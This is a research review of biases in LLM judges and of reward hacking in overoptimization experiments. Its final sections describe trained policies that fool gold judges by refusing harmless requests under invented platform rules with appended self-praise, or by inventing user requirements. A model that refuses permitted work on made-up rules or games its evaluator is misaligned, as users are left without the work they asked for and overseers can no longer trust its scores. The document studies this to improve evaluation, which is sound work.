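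AlpacaEval's length correction reduces the effect of asking for longer answers. Prompting the benchmark's baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction narrowed the range much less for an older GPT-4 model, whose raw rate varied from 9.4% to 23.2% and whose corrected rate varied from 21.6% to 33.8%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% as its target length changed.

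These changes may partly reflect real differences in content, but the regression can also miss a length bonus. It estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts where the model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts where it didn't. If training lengthens every answer by a similar amount, as tends to happen in overoptimization experiments, the length term is nearly constant and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general lead. The correction could then leave much of the length bonus in place.

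The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is modest evidence that the correction works, because the improvement has a p-value of 0.07 and Arena voters may also like long answers. The evidence also comes from comparing very different models, so the correction may work less well on checkpoints of one policy.

### When length is part of quality

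Judges seem to reward length mainly when it adds information. Hu and colleagues split a judge's preference into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. They measured information mass with conditional entropy and found that it rises with word count. But when they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, the repeated version won less than 50% of the time against the single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, even though their information mass was similar to the originals'.

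They then checked the length correction against 25 human raters. GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's questions under three sets of instructions, and the raters and a GPT-4 judge compared those answers with its ordinary ones.

| Instructions | People's win rate (%) | Judge's win rate (%) | Judge's length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
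| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The uncorrected judge's win rates were closer to the human raters' in all three cases. This isn't an entirely fair test, because the raters saw answers of different lengths, while the correction estimates a preference between answers of equal length. In a fairer experiment, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands and compared each answer with a baseline from the same band. The human raters' win rates were 29.6%, 58.9% and 56.0%, and the judge's uncorrected rates were within about a point of these. The length-controlled rates in the table differ from these human rates by 5 to 7 points. Matching answers by length therefore worked better than correcting with a regression, at least for these prompts.

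Matching also reduced people's preference for the third set of answers, from 66.7% to 56.0%. People evidently valued much of what the extra length provided, so a researcher who treats the whole length effect as judge bias will underestimate the improvement.

The same method gives the clearest estimate of how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues used it to compare the Tülu 2 family of open models before and after DPO, which made their answers roughly 40% longer. The last column compares the two gains in log-odds.

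| Model size | Gain against the usual baseline (points) | Gain against a length-matched baseline (points) | Share of gain remaining in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 | 56% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 | 67% |

Length accounts for between a third and a half of the judged gain here. These shares are rough because all the win rates are below 20%, so small errors in them change the shares a lot.

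Removing the whole length effect can also move the apparent peak in an overoptimization curve. In the example below, part of the real improvement comes from fuller content, but the judge gives too much credit for length. The corrected score removes all the credit for length, including the part justified by fuller content.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
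| Quality from fuller content | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other quality | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **True quality** | 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Judge's credit for length | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| **Uncorrected score** | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| **Length-controlled score** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

True quality peaks at checkpoint 3. The uncorrected score never falls, while the corrected score peaks before that and ends where it started, as if training had achieved nothing. Reporting both scores with average length would at least show that the conclusion depends on how we treat length.

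### Lists, bold text and tone

A policy can also gain from features that a length correction ignores. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested six in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and made copies with only that feature removed. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for bold text, 88.8% for an affirmative tone, 87.3% for links, 86.8% for emojis, 80.5% for exclamation marks and 75.8% for lists.

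These figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary win rate. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference for bold text can decide every comparison, but it may rarely matter when one answer is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues did find cases where formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but they didn't measure how common this is.

People like some of the same features that LLM judges like. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers had bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. This suggests that GPT-4 prefers bold text more strongly than people do, though the two datasets contain different models and prompts, and better models may use more bold text.

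Training can make bold text and lists much more common. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88% by adding comparisons that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the original training data. They then trained policies on a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. PPO and an online version of DPO increased the use of both features more than ordinary DPO did, because in those two methods the reward model kept scoring the policy's newest answers.

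Style control extends the length correction to such features. Dubois and colleagues note that a researcher can add a term to the regression for each one, such as the difference in the number of list items. But the correction covers only the features that researchers include, and removing one bias doesn't necessarily reduce the others. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Style control can also remove credit for real quality, since a numbered list is often the clearest way to give instructions.

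### When the gold reward exposes padding

A gold scorer that somewhat favours longer answers can still penalise extreme padding. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps with word count as the only reward. Unlike Singhal's formula, this reward has no target length, so longer answers always score higher. The gold reward, which came from a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI feedback, rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell sharply while the word-count reward kept climbing. Kim and Seo point out that Singhal's runs lasted at most 400 steps, which may be why they showed no such fall.

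GPT-4's scores for the length-trained policy were more mixed:

| Measure | Starting policy | Trained on length |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-Bench win rate (%) | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| MT-Bench score | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Average tokens per answer | 126 | 351 |
| Relevant sentences (%) | 85.9 | 76.5 |

Vicuna-Bench shows a large improvement, AlpacaEval shows almost no change and MT-Bench shows a decline, although all three use GPT-4 as the judge. A judge's length bias can therefore have very different effects depending on the questions and the grading format.

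In a second set of runs, Kim and Seo started from AlpacaFarm's policy and multiplied the length reward by a penalty for repeated phrases. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 23.2% to 41.6%, but the score on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with reference answers, fell from 34.9 to 13.1. That score counts words shared with the reference answer, so it penalizes long answers even when they are correct, but the policy had still become much worse at giving the expected answer.

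### Have newer judges improved?

The direct tests of length and formatting bias described here mostly used GPT-4 models that are now several generations old, so their figures are poor estimates of the bias in a 2026 judge. We also can't tell from them whether the bias has shrunk.

Without a rubric, the three newer models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel usually preferred the shorter answers, which is some indirect evidence about the effect of length. But the longer answers also contained more factual errors, so the experiment doesn't isolate length.

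A researcher can measure formatting bias in any current judge by repeating Zhang's test. With 200 pairs for each feature, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, which is easily small enough to detect biases as large as GPT-4 Turbo's. To measure how far the judge's preference for length exceeds people's, the researcher can compare answers with length-matched baselines and have people grade some of the same pairs.

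## Do judges favour their own outputs and those of related models?

A judge may give extra credit to answers written in its own style, which is harder to measure than the number of words or bullet points. Part of this credit is deserved, because the models that researchers choose as judges usually write good answers. The undeserved part matters in overoptimization experiments because one model is often used in several roles, and training can move the policy's answers towards or away from that model's style.

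### Recognizing and preferring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, comes from recognizing its own text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people and the other two models, without being told who wrote them. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written.

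GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did somewhat better than chance. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, those two passed 90%. The fine-tuned versions that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, in a roughly linear relationship.

This suggests that recognition causes preference, but doesn't prove it. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so both could depend on something simpler, such as how confidently a model answers. In a test with false author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as theirs on one set of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

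Panickssery and colleagues didn't control for the true quality of the summaries. They had indirect evidence that some of the preference was undeserved, because when two models were compared with each other, their self-preference scores added up to more than 100%. If both scores are 60%, for example, at least one model overrates its own summaries, but the scores don't show which.

### How much self-preference is deserved?

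The strongest reply to worries about self-preference is that a capable judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

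On maths, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. These figures are compatible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose that, in 100 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the judge's own answer is correct in 96 and it always chooses correctly in those. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, it is wrong only about 3.4 times. Most of its self-preference is then deserved, even though it usually fails to reject its own wrong answers.

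A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer is self-preference. The table gives five of their results. For AlpacaEval and the summaries, "wrong" means that other language models judged the answer worse.

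| Judge | Task | Vote for its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

These votes are average probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 86%. Across all the experiments Roytburg and colleagues re-ran, about nine-tenths of the measured self-preference disappeared. In their version of Panickssery's summary task, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own weaker summaries less than other models' weaker ones. That result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were weaker. The self-preference that remained was often largest in the bigger models, which researchers tend to choose as gold judges.

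A judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones is still a poor gold judge. But if its mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer, a change in the policy's style alone shouldn't make those mistakes more or less common.

### Preference for the same family

The test with another model's wrong answer can miss a preference for related models, because if the other model comes from the judge's own family, the subtraction also removes some of that preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the preference directly, using judges and answers from four families of open models. Every judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders.

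Judges gave answers from their own model family more support than other judges gave the same answers. The difference was 7.6 points for Yi and Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. For example, the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. This comparison keeps the answers fixed because some families write better answers than others. That difference in quality mostly explains how much more support a judge gives its own family than other families, a gap that had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength in the same data.

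The average lift of 6.7 points may understate the preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. This happened in 55% of pairs. Among the remaining pairs the lift was 21 points, though these come disproportionately from the judges that reversed less often.

Judges may favour text that they find easy to predict. On average, a judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this predictability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. That doesn't show that predictability causes the preference, since good answers might also be more predictable. All four model families date from 2024, so newer judges may differ.

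### Preference leakage

A policy can also pick up a judge's style from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the extra score a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. They fine-tuned two small models on answers to 30,000 prompts, using separate sets of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

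The leakage score is how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that the related judge gives the student a win rate of about 62% and the other judge about 38%. The table shows the scores for Mistral 7B students trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini.

| Source of the training answers | Leakage score (%) |
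|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9 |
| A different series from the same developer | 2.8 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage towards their own students when compared with each other. Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and it was greatest for the smallest students. The effect of student size is a concern for overoptimization experiments, which usually train small policies.

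The judges identified their students' text no better than chance, so leakage doesn't seem to require recognition. A small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time, which suggests each kept a distinct style. Rewriting the answers to remove style lowered one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise reports that putting answers into a uniform style reduces self-preference.

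The leakage score depended heavily on the kind of training, and was only 5.2% when the judge labelled preferences for DPO instead of writing the answers. A student that copies the judge's answers learns its style directly, and preference labels probably carry much less information about that style.

### How each overlap bends the gold curve

Like other judge biases, a bonus for the judge's own style distorts the shape of the gold curve only if training changes how much of that style the policy's answers have. The table lists the most likely direction of the distortion for each overlap.

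| What the gold judge or its relative also does | Likely change in the bonus during training | Effect on the gold curve |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a family with the starting policy | Shrinks if the policy drifts away | Can invent or exaggerate a decline |
| Writes the starting policy's demonstrations | Shrinks if the policy drifts away | Can invent or exaggerate a decline |
| Labels the preference data | Grows as the policy learns the labels | Can hide a decline |
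| Supplies or trains the proxy | Grows as the policy learns to please it | Can hide a decline |
| Writes the baseline answers | Stays the same, but benefits the baseline | Lowers the curve without much change in its shape |

These are predictions, because the leakage and family studies graded finished models rather than successive checkpoints. The effects could be large compared with the declines researchers look for. Suppose a policy is first trained on demonstrations from the gold judge, which give it 12 undeserved points of win rate. A leakage score of 23.6% implies about that much if the true win rate is midway between the two judges' estimates. If training on human preferences then removes half the borrowed style, the gold win rate falls by 6 points even though quality has not dropped.

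Labelling creates the opposite problem, which may be why the win rate never fell with AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator. DPO's score of 5.2% suggests a smaller bonus, but a policy trained much harder against the same labels might gain more.

Choosing the proxy and the gold judge from different families doesn't guarantee independence. Liu and colleagues used different families but trained their small judges on the gold judge's scores, so a policy that scored well with the small judges could also pick up the gold judge's preferences.

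When one model does several of these jobs, the effects can partly cancel. If the gold judge wrote the demonstrations and labelled the preferences, the labels may keep the policy close to its initial style. The scores would then be too high throughout, but the trend could be about right.

Researchers could track part of this bias with little extra compute by recording how predictable the policy's answers are to the gold judge at each checkpoint. If predictability and the gold score rise together, the judge may be rewarding familiarity. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so a rise would justify reading the answers but wouldn't prove bias.

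### Why a panel of judges may not help

A common remedy is to use several judges, as in the three-model panel that graded rubric-trained policies. If each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. If all three always err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

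Real panels probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all the judges err together on 10% of answers, and their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote of three judges is then wrong about 13% of the time. Adding judges brings this closer to 10%, but never below it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the equivalent result for numerical scores. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's mean error is

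σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.625σ², the same as for 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot reduce it below 0.5σ², the variance for two independent judges.

Disagreement within a panel doesn't reveal shared errors. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, so it shrinks as the errors become more alike. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure an error they all share. If every judge adds one point to answers that begin with a compliment, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality.

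They then show that a panel overrates the answer it picks from K candidates by an expected √(2v log K) at most, where v limits the spread of the panel's mean error. This excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the errors are normally distributed with σ = 1, the bound for 16 candidates is 2.4 points with one judge and 1.9 with the four correlated judges. An unlimited panel would lower the bound only to 1.7. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises each bound by about 40%.

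The bound assumes that the judges' scores are on a common scale, that the varying part of their errors averages zero over the candidates for each prompt, and that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. These assumptions suit best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce the answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors continue to meet the same assumptions as the search proceeds.

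Their tests on real models give modest support. In one, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, panels of five evaluators picked from 32 answers to school maths problems, and were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

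Their analysis concerns a panel that picks the answers, but correlated errors also matter when the panel only grades them. Suppose the proxy and the gold panel have normally distributed errors with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and neither error depends on true quality. If the proxy overrates the selected answers by two points, the panel will overrate them by one point on average, so the gap between the two scores will show only half of the proxy's error.

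### Evidence that would settle it

It is still plausible that, for open-ended answers, judges prefer their own style because it is better. A policy that moves towards a strong judge's style may be learning to explain things more clearly. People did prefer AlpacaFarm's GPT-4-trained policy to the policy it started from.

Comparisons with human labels suggest that not all of the preference is deserved. Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's or a related model's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. Awuni and colleagues found that adding human verdicts to their analysis didn't reduce the family effect, but their two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed real differences in quality.

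An overoptimization study could test the reply by having people grade answers from several checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. A related judge and an unrelated judge of similar ability would grade the same answers. If the related judge's scores rise by more than the human ratings do, the excess is bias, at least when human preference is the target. If the human ratings rise just as much, the policy's higher score is justified. The unrelated judge can't replace the human ratings, because when the two judges disagree, either one could be wrong.

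Rewriting the answers in a neutral style without changing their content would help identify the cause. If the related judge's scores then drop much more than people's scores do, the judge was giving undeserved credit for style.

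## Can a policy learn to deceive the gold judge itself?

Liu and colleagues found that a policy can earn high scores from a gold judge without attempting the task. Their policy learned to refuse harmless requests and persuade the judge that refusing was correct. Length, formatting and a familiar style can also inflate a policy's score when it does attempt the task.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that giving every question the same unrelated answer can achieve top win rates on benchmarks scored by LLM judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned its method through ordinary training against a different judge.

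### Two kinds of training judge

Liu and colleagues' training judges were Qwen3 models trained on scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The non-reasoning judges learned only to output a score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the gold judge's scores. The researchers then used each judge to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

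The gold score eventually fell with every non-reasoning judge. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. The gold score also fell at all four strengths of KL penalty that Liu and colleagues tried with that judge.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher than with its non-reasoning counterpart and then declined more mildly.

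### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. In one example, a user asks for an essay about personal habits. The policy refuses on the grounds that the platform's rules forbid it. It then writes as if its answer had ended, adds a favourable review of its own refusal, and makes up platform rules that ban exactly what the user requested. If those answers were a random sample with no exceptions, the policy probably used the strategy at least 97% of the time.

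The gold judge gave this answer a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented policy as real and repeated the self-review in the answer almost word for word. It also stated that the answer contained nothing adversarial, so it made the check its instructions required and got it wrong.

Two features of judging probably make this possible. A judge usually gets only the request and the answer, so it can't check whether the platform really has such a rule. It also can't mark every refusal as a failure, because some requests should be refused. The person who wanted the essay, by contrast, would see at once that the answer was useless.

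The self-review resembles the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the Llama policy added a false account of what the task allowed, which made the praise appear justified.

The judge's original prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and instructed the judge to give adversarial answers very low scores. Liu and colleagues tried to fix the prompt by changing its format, content and structure, adding rules aimed at this strategy, and putting rules in the system message, which the model should treat as more authoritative than the text it is grading. The judge still missed the deception, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection, in which text posing as instructions tries to take control of a model, and the policy had never been trained against the revised prompts.

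### The same policy in front of GPT-4.1

The strategy also worked on a different judge. Liu and colleagues entered the policy in Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. They also entered a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers. These are the scores after Arena-Hard's correction for length and formatting:

| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
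|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy trained with the single-score judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Even 39.1% is remarkable for an 8-billion-parameter model, since Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger relative, scores 8.2%.

The judge's instructions may explain why the single-score policy did so much worse on hard prompts. For those prompts, Arena-Hard's instructions have GPT-4.1 write its own answer before comparing the two it received. That answer gives the judge some evidence that the task isn't forbidden. The instructions for creative-writing prompts omit this step. The two sets of prompts also use different baselines, so the instructions may not be the whole reason.

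Having the judge write its own answer first does not reliably prevent deception, because the pairwise policy still scored 86.2% on the same hard prompts. That policy does attempt the task, but it invents extra requirements, attributes them to the user and then meets them. In one example, the user wants a script that takes screenshots from a video. The judge, GPT-4.1, accepted the invented requirements, reproduced the policy's script as its own answer, and then criticized the baseline, o3-mini, for ignoring requirements the user never set. The winning script probably doesn't run, since it appears to call a function that the video library lacks.

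The correction for length and formatting removed only part of the pairwise policy's advantage. Without the correction, that policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. The single-score policy's uncorrected scores were 85.6% and 34.4%, so the correction raised them. Neither result is surprising, because the correction adjusts for length and formatting, not for false claims about the task.

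GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b differ in their prompts, grading formats and the questions they grade, but both judges come from OpenAI. So Arena-Hard's results don't show that the same answers would fool a judge from another developer.

### Which training judges produced the rising gold score?

Liu and colleagues varied how they made the training judge. The agreement column shows how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

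| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4 billion, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
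| 8 billion, medium-length distilled reasoning | 86.0 | Improves, but less on average |
| 8 billion, short distilled reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium |

Distillation made the biggest difference. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone produced the same kind of decline as judges that didn't reason. Policies also did better by the gold score when their judge wrote more. The three distilled 8-billion-parameter judges averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies trained with an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge, which had no training on the gold judge's scores or reasoning, quickly got higher marks from that judge but barely improved their gold scores.

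Rubrics didn't substitute for reasoning. The gold judge wrote criteria for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used them both when it learned to grade and when it was used to train policies. It had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still hacked it. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of whether a judge will be hacked during policy training.

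The pairwise experiments showed the same pattern. A non-reasoning judge picked the gold judge's preferred answer 90.0% of the time, and a reasoning judge did so 94.8% of the time. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge produced the policy that nearly matched o3.

### Did the training judges copy the gold judge's weaknesses?

One possible explanation is that distillation passes on the gold judge's mistakes along with its skill. This is an inference from the ablations, and it depends on distinguishing flaws that only the training judge has from flaws that both judges share. A policy that exploits the first kind gains proxy reward but loses gold reward, while exploiting shared flaws raises both scores.

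A judge trained only on the gold judge's scores has to find its own way of predicting them. It may rely on shortcuts that work on ordinary answers but that the gold judge doesn't use, which would give it many flaws the gold judge doesn't share. A judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning learns its procedure, and may learn its mistakes too. For example, if the gold judge checks whether a refusal was justified but trusts the answer's own account of the rules, the trained judge may do the same. A policy that learns to exploit this mistake in the trained judge could then use it to deceive the gold judge as well.

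A simpler explanation is that distillation may just remove flaws specific to each training judge, leaving the policy with no easy tricks and pushing it towards arguments that fool language models in general. The policy's success against GPT-4.1 favours this explanation, since none of the training judges learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right.

A simple test would be to give the Llama policy's deceptive answers to the judges that learned to reason without distillation. If those judges reject the answers and the distilled judges accept them, distillation probably copied the weakness. If both accept them, the weakness is probably general, and the policies trained without distillation probably learned to exploit easier flaws first.

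### Why the jump came late and mainly in one model

A policy can learn a trick only after producing it by chance and being rewarded for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how far this explains which of a judge's flaws a policy exploits. They planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in a small model's fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained the model with GRPO on maths problems against seven judges. Before each run, they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest product was always the first to increase sharply. The kind the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs.

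Exploitation began after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of the trick. A trick that needs about 500 would take off around step 100 if it were rewarded five times per training step, but around step 1,000 if it were rewarded once every two steps. The real delay would be shorter because the trick becomes more common during training. Liu and colleagues used different batches and rewards, but a rare, very effective strategy would still produce the kind of curve they saw, with slow progress for hundreds of steps and then a sudden climb.

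The Llama policy's strategy has several parts, so it probably didn't appear all at once. Lyu and colleagues saw one trick replace another in several runs. GRPO rewards an answer for beating the average of its group, so once most answers use a trick that works fairly well, only answers with a more reliable trick can beat that average. A plain refusal with an excuse might have come first, and the self-review and the invented policy might have followed because each raised the score a little further.

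The starting model would matter for the same reasons. Liu and colleagues report that their Qwen policies performed worse than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, which they attribute to the different base model. Llama-3.1-8B may have refused more requests at the start. It may also have had more to gain from a trick. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy usually failed. When one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.5 standard deviations, but when six do, each gets only about 0.5. If the Qwen models' honest answers already scored well, a trick would have earned a smaller advantage. Measuring each model's refusal rate and average score before training would show whether either guess is plausible.

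### Did the run succeed?

If gpt-oss-120b's scores are gold by definition, the run succeeded, even though its output would not satisfy anyone who wanted an essay. The gold curve could have looked the same if the policy had really been learning to write.

To see why the curve doesn't show the failure, suppose an honest answer gets 5 from both the gold judge and the user, while a deceptive one gets 9 from the gold judge and 0 from the user. The training judge gives both answers 9.

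| Share of deceptive answers | Gold score | User's score | Gap between proxy and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When a policy deceives the gold judge, the gap between the proxy and gold scores closes as the answers get worse. Yang and colleagues define reward hacking as a high training reward combined with a large gap between those scores on unfamiliar prompts. That definition suits their experiments, where the gold score fell, but in this case the most deceptive policy would appear to hack the reward least.

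Liu and colleagues suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not only its scores, can be critical. Their ablations support this as a way to train policies that satisfy gpt-oss-120b, but don't show that it produces better answers, because the policies with the highest scores had stopped answering. With the non-reasoning judges, the falling gold score was at least a warning to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A researcher who saw the score rising would probably keep training.

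Some of the slow rise before step 700 may have been real improvement. Human ratings of the earlier checkpoints could show whether it was, and whether the policy was ever better than the model it started from.

### Related results since March 2026

No one seems to have published a direct replication. The original evidence is limited to one gold judge and three policies with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest effect appeared in one of the three. Several later experiments are relevant to parts of the result.

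Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a similar jump that happened by accident. Su trained Qwen3-4B to answer factual questions, using GPT-4o to judge answers during training and to grade a separate set of questions. Around step 400, the scores on both sets rose sharply. At the end of training, in a sample of 150 of the separate questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, compared with 5.3% for the starting model. Only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. GPT-4o had the reference answers when grading, and five repeat gradings gave nearly the same result.

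This model had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented background sections, which is cruder than inventing a policy. The jump happened in one of 16 runs, and Su never saw it again after switching to a much shorter judge prompt. That is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem, because 15 of the 16 original runs had been normal too.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives more mixed evidence on whether deception transfers between judges. Small policies trained on school maths learned to write fluent wrong solutions that their Qwen judges accepted, and a Llama judge then graded the same solutions. Transfer was scored on a scale where 0 means the Llama judge accepted wrong answers no more often than before the policy's training and 1 means it accepted all of them. Solutions that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18. Those that had fooled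 two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though some of these were correct answers that the grading program had misread. Transfer across model families was therefore partial at best. This fits the idea that a policy trained against a better judge has to find tricks that work more widely, but the ranges are too rough to be sure.

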